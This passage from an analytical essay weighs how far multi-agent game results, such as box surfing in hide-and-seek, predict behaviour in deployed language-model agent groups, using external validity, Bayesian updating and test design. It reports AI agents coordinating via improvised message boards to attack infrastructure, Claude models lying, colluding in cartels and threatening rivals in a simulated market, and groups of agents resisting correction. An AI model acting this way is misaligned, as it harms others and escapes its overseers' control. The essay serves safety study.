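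The incident also involved only one developer. Nearly all the agents ran on one model and read the same messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the about 700 agents that joined the attack are closer to one observation than to 700. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their own models, but an attack alone is weak evidence about whether agents adapt to one another.

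Finally, OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have caught the problem. It calls the incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In experiments after the attack, running models with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. METR thinks the usual cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

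These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was outside METR's remit. A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring for a large group than for a single agent. Suppose that one agent in 100 would open an improvised channel without the safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would still open a channel is

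1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

These rates are invented, and OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, which are a later and more serious step than leaving a note. But one agent is enough to open a channel, and in July most of the agents already using the board joined the attack. Safeguards might still stop the others from joining. OpenAI would have to test a whole group of agents that can reach each other, with the production safeguards on, to find out.

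## Deciding how far a game result should change an estimate

A developer who has read about box surfing and the Hugging Face attack still has to decide what they imply for the agents their company plans to release next month. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use animal tests to predict what a substance will do to people. Philosophers of science call this the problem of external validity, or extrapolation.

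### From rats to people

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) examines when such an inference is justified. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to learn which animal they resemble. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage is similar in all of them. In the second, mice neutralise the product very effectively, while rats and people do not, so rats were the better model for people.

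Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the population they can study, then compare only the steps where the target is most likely to differ. A late step that every effect must pass through is especially useful, because if the effect reaches that step in the target, nothing earlier has blocked it. The inference works only if both populations have the relevant mechanism and no difference between them blocks it in the target.

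For hide-and-seek, the mechanism runs roughly like this:

a counterpart adapts → the old strategy earns less → the agent tries something else → an alternative works → something keeps it in use.

In a group of deployed agents, the last step is the one to check first. The training algorithm performed this step in the game, and without a substitute for that algorithm, no strategy lasts long enough for a counterpart to respond to it.

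Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method helps much with predictions, at least when researchers rely on statistics from the target. In Steel's aflatoxin example, people had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether one had caused the other. A prediction concerns something nobody has tried yet. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region. People in another region might use the nets for fishing, and infection figures from there can't show this before anyone hands out nets. Handing them out would show whether they reduce malaria there, but would also make the first region's result unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

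Howick, Glasziou and Aronson argue in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013) that even the aflatoxin research doesn't escape the circle, because it relied on studies of human cells, which made the rat studies redundant. They also warn that a mechanism can look complete when it isn't. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack, but in a trial, 4.5% of patients on either of two such drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on a placebo.

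The circle is less of a problem for a developer than for a doctor, because the developer can test one link of the mechanism with little effort. Khosrowi suggests a similar test for bed nets, trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region. A developer could put a harmless trick into a group's shared memory and see whether other agents pick it up, without deploying the system. But the complaint about redundancy has some force against the games. We now have results from groups of language models, so hide-and-seek adds little to what we know about how such groups behave. It is more useful for deciding which links to check and how long to keep testing.

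### What can happen and how often it does

Even a successful extrapolation of this kind doesn't show how often the effect will occur. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out Steel's central result, which applies when a cause promotes an effect in the animals and its different pathways don't work against each other. The cause then also promotes the effect in people as long as the mechanism is unblocked in more than 0% of them, even if that is only one person in a million. Similarly, box surfing can support the claim that some deployed groups will invent unlisted strategies, but not a claim about what share will.

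Estimating a rate would require counting all runs, including the uneventful ones, under conditions like those of the deployment. Darius and colleagues define risk by the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, but their scenarios, such as trading agents that come to collude in an energy market, are meant to identify risks. Scenarios can't replace a count because they don't measure how often the events occur.

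Whether a developer needs to know the rate depends on the cost of the precaution. A precaution that costs c and could prevent a loss L pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least c/L. If the possible loss is $1 million, a $1,000 alarm needs to lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, so knowing that the event is possible may be reason enough to buy it. A $500,000 delay would have to lower the chance by 50 points, and nobody can justify the delay without some idea of the rate.

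### Updating on one game and on five

Bayes' rule turns a result into a change of estimate. Let G be the claim that the pattern is general, meaning that agents that adapt to one another in a rich environment usually come up with unlisted strategies, outside games as well as in them. Then

odds on G afterwards = odds on G before × P(result if G is true) / P(result if G is false).

Suppose, for illustration, that we start at even odds that G is true, and that a surprise like box surfing is three times as likely if G is true as if it is false. The odds on G become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

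If four more games also produce surprises and each multiplies the odds by 3, the odds reach 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or 99.6%. Five games don't justify that much confidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the results are independent of each other both when G is true and when G is false. They may not be, because many of the best-known surprises come from agents that learned through self-play. If something peculiar to self-play produces surprises in board games and physics simulators, one surprise makes the next four likely even if G is false, so their ratios fall towards 1.

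Researchers also reported these games because something surprising had happened. Suppose ten teams each train agents on a game, and each team has a 30% chance of a surprise if G is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio for any one team is still 3. But if we hear only that at least one team had a surprise, the ratio is

(1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.972 / 0.651 ≈ 1.5.

Even odds then become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. With 100 teams, the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1, because at least one team would see a surprise either way.

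Using a single ratio of 1.5 for all five games roughly allows for both problems. That may be too low, since five reports from different games are stronger evidence than one, but nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were. The final estimate also depends on the starting one, so a sceptic who gave G a 10% chance would move only to about 14%.

### What a clean test allows

A developer can also test the agents themselves. Suppose 300 independent runs produce no unlisted strategy. If such a strategy appears in a share p of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

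p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% per run, but a product with 10,000 runs a day could still have up to 100 surprises daily.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs are 300 agents in ten groups, and each group shares a memory, the developer has ten independent observations. The same formula with 10 in place of 300 gives an upper limit of about 26%.

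Even with full independence, the limit holds only for the same agents, the same partners and the same duration. Co-adaptation changes all three. Once agents save notes, they and their partners are no longer the ones the developer tested. If each run begins with the notes from the last one, the relevant duration is the age of the memory, which soon exceeds the length of any test. Three hundred penalties against Ben before he thinks of the wheelbarrow give little idea of what Ana will try afterwards.

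Releasing a product can also change the conditions under which the developer tested it. Steel calls this a structure-altering intervention, and Trott repeats Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Almost everyone gained at first, but two crops needed faster harvesting, so landowners rented machines. This hurt labourers' wages and reduced the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure their help. A correct study of the village before the project could have missed these changes. Similarly, if a bargaining agent passes 300 tests against today's customers and then succeeds after release, its success may give those customers a reason to buy bargaining agents of their own.

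A clean result can also become out of date. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that this is a potentially large source of error when the thing under study changes quickly, as language models do.

### The same evidence for two deployments

In one hypothetical deployment, a shop's customer-service agent deals with customers' personal assistants. Both agents have frozen weights, each conversation takes a few minutes, and neither side keeps anything afterwards. In another, 50 agents manage a retailer's stock for a year. They share a memory, all work towards one profit figure, and keep the notes that seem to raise it.

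We can apply the estimate of G to either deployment by multiplying it by the chance that the mechanism operates there. The 5% and 80% below are illustrative guesses. The resulting estimates cover only surprises that come from mutual adaptation.

| | Customer-service pair | Stock-management group |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps a new strategy in use | Nothing after the conversation ends | Shared notes, which agents keep if profit rises |
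| Chance that the mechanism operates | 5% | 80% |
| Estimate before the games (G at 50%) | 2.5% | 40% |
| Estimate after the games (G at 60%) | 3% | 48% |
| When a clean test stops applying | When someone changes a model, its instructions or the kind of customer | When the memory grows older than any in the test |

So the same five games change one estimate by half a percentage point and the other by eight points. For the customer-service pair, the developer can largely ignore hide-and-seek. The attack on KataGo is more relevant, because a fraudster who keeps trying can learn the weaknesses of an agent that never changes.

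The pair also needs testing for failures that have nothing to do with inventive strategies. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between agents in which one abandons its role and begins to mirror the other, as if a shop's agent started talking like the customer. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 set-ups and found echoing in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and subject. Advanced reasoning models still echoed 32.8% of the time, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Echoing arose in longer conversations, from about seven agent turns, and requiring structured responses cut it to 9%. Neither agent gains anything by echoing, so the study is poor evidence for the pattern in the games. But it is far more useful to the shop than box surfing, because it measures how often the failure occurs.

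For the stock-management group, the games justify a moderate increase in the estimate. Because the agents share a goal, private codes seem more likely than an arms race, unless suppliers' agents start responding to them. The July incident should count for more than any of the games because it involved language models that shared messages and ran for several days. The developer can also check the 80% figure. If agents keep notes whether or not profit rises, the link between notes and profit is weaker than it looks, and the estimate should come down.

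### The case against toy experiments

Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) repeats her objection that toy experiments are not robust evidence about advanced agents. Her earlier article for the Cooperative AI Foundation gives reasons beyond the simplicity of the scenarios. Classic games appear in the training data, and models may recognise a test and behave differently. Current models also pursue goals rather poorly, so an agent may cooperate because it has not noticed that it could gain by cheating, and a tester could mistake this for a safe disposition. More complex scenarios don't solve the problem, because they make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

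Tilli proposes that researchers study properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments at a cost to itself, can deceive others, or punishes those who break a norm. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property, using many different tasks, and separately establish how it affects what happens in groups. For example, one earlier study found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Her 2026 paper includes properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Researchers would still use simulated scenarios, but mainly to check predictions based on the properties. She acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and that leaving out an important one could make earlier work obsolete.

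The best reply comes from her colleague Anderson, although he doesn't address her paper directly. He argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups, and cites a result showing that agents which each accept correction can be incorrigible as a group. If so, a list of individual properties may leave out what matters most, and nobody would know which interactive properties to add without first watching groups. He also describes a toy experiment that helped to identify the cause of bad behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

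Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training, the comparison can't show which was responsible, and it can't be used to estimate how often a model would form cartels in a real market. But it does support a causal claim, which a list of the model's properties would not. Tilli's objection is stronger against clean results than against failures. An incompetent agent can pass a toy test for the wrong reasons, but an agent that forms a cartel in a toy market has shown that it can, even if it may behave better or worse elsewhere.

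### An experiment that could separate the two positions

A developer could extend Anthropic's comparison by training two versions of one model. Both would get the same amount of further RL on the same tasks, but one would train alone and the other alongside agents that were also learning. The developer would then test each version alone and in groups of 20, for one hour, ten hours and 100 hours, in a sealed and realistic copy of an office network. A lone agent would get as many tokens as a whole group, so that the group couldn't do better just by making more attempts.

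Before the first run, people who know the environment, including some sceptics, would list every strategy they expected and give the list to someone outside the company. Afterwards, judges would compare what the agents did with the list. As far as possible, the judges would not know which version they were judging. Both sides would also have to commit to predictions.

| Result | Best explanation |
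|---|---|
| Groups find no more unlisted strategies than lone agents, however long they run | The sceptic is right, at least about this environment |
| Groups find more, the gap widens with time, and multi-agent training widens it further | Mutual adaptation keeps producing new strategies, as the affirmative side claims |
| Groups find more from the first hour, but the gap stays the same | Dividing up the work helps, without continuing adaptation |
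| Multi-agent training helps lone agents as much as groups | The training improved general skill |

Such an experiment would be expensive. The developer would need about 140 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of runs with an unlisted strategy. Two versions, two group sizes and three durations make 12 conditions, or 1,680 runs, and half of those would involve 20 agents each. The models might also recognise the test, though this would distort the comparison less if both versions did so equally often.

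The result could still move an estimate much further than the games do. Suppose the affirmative side gives a widening gap an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. Someone who is 60% confident in the affirmative side after reading about the games would move to about 92% if the gap widened and to 25% if it did not.
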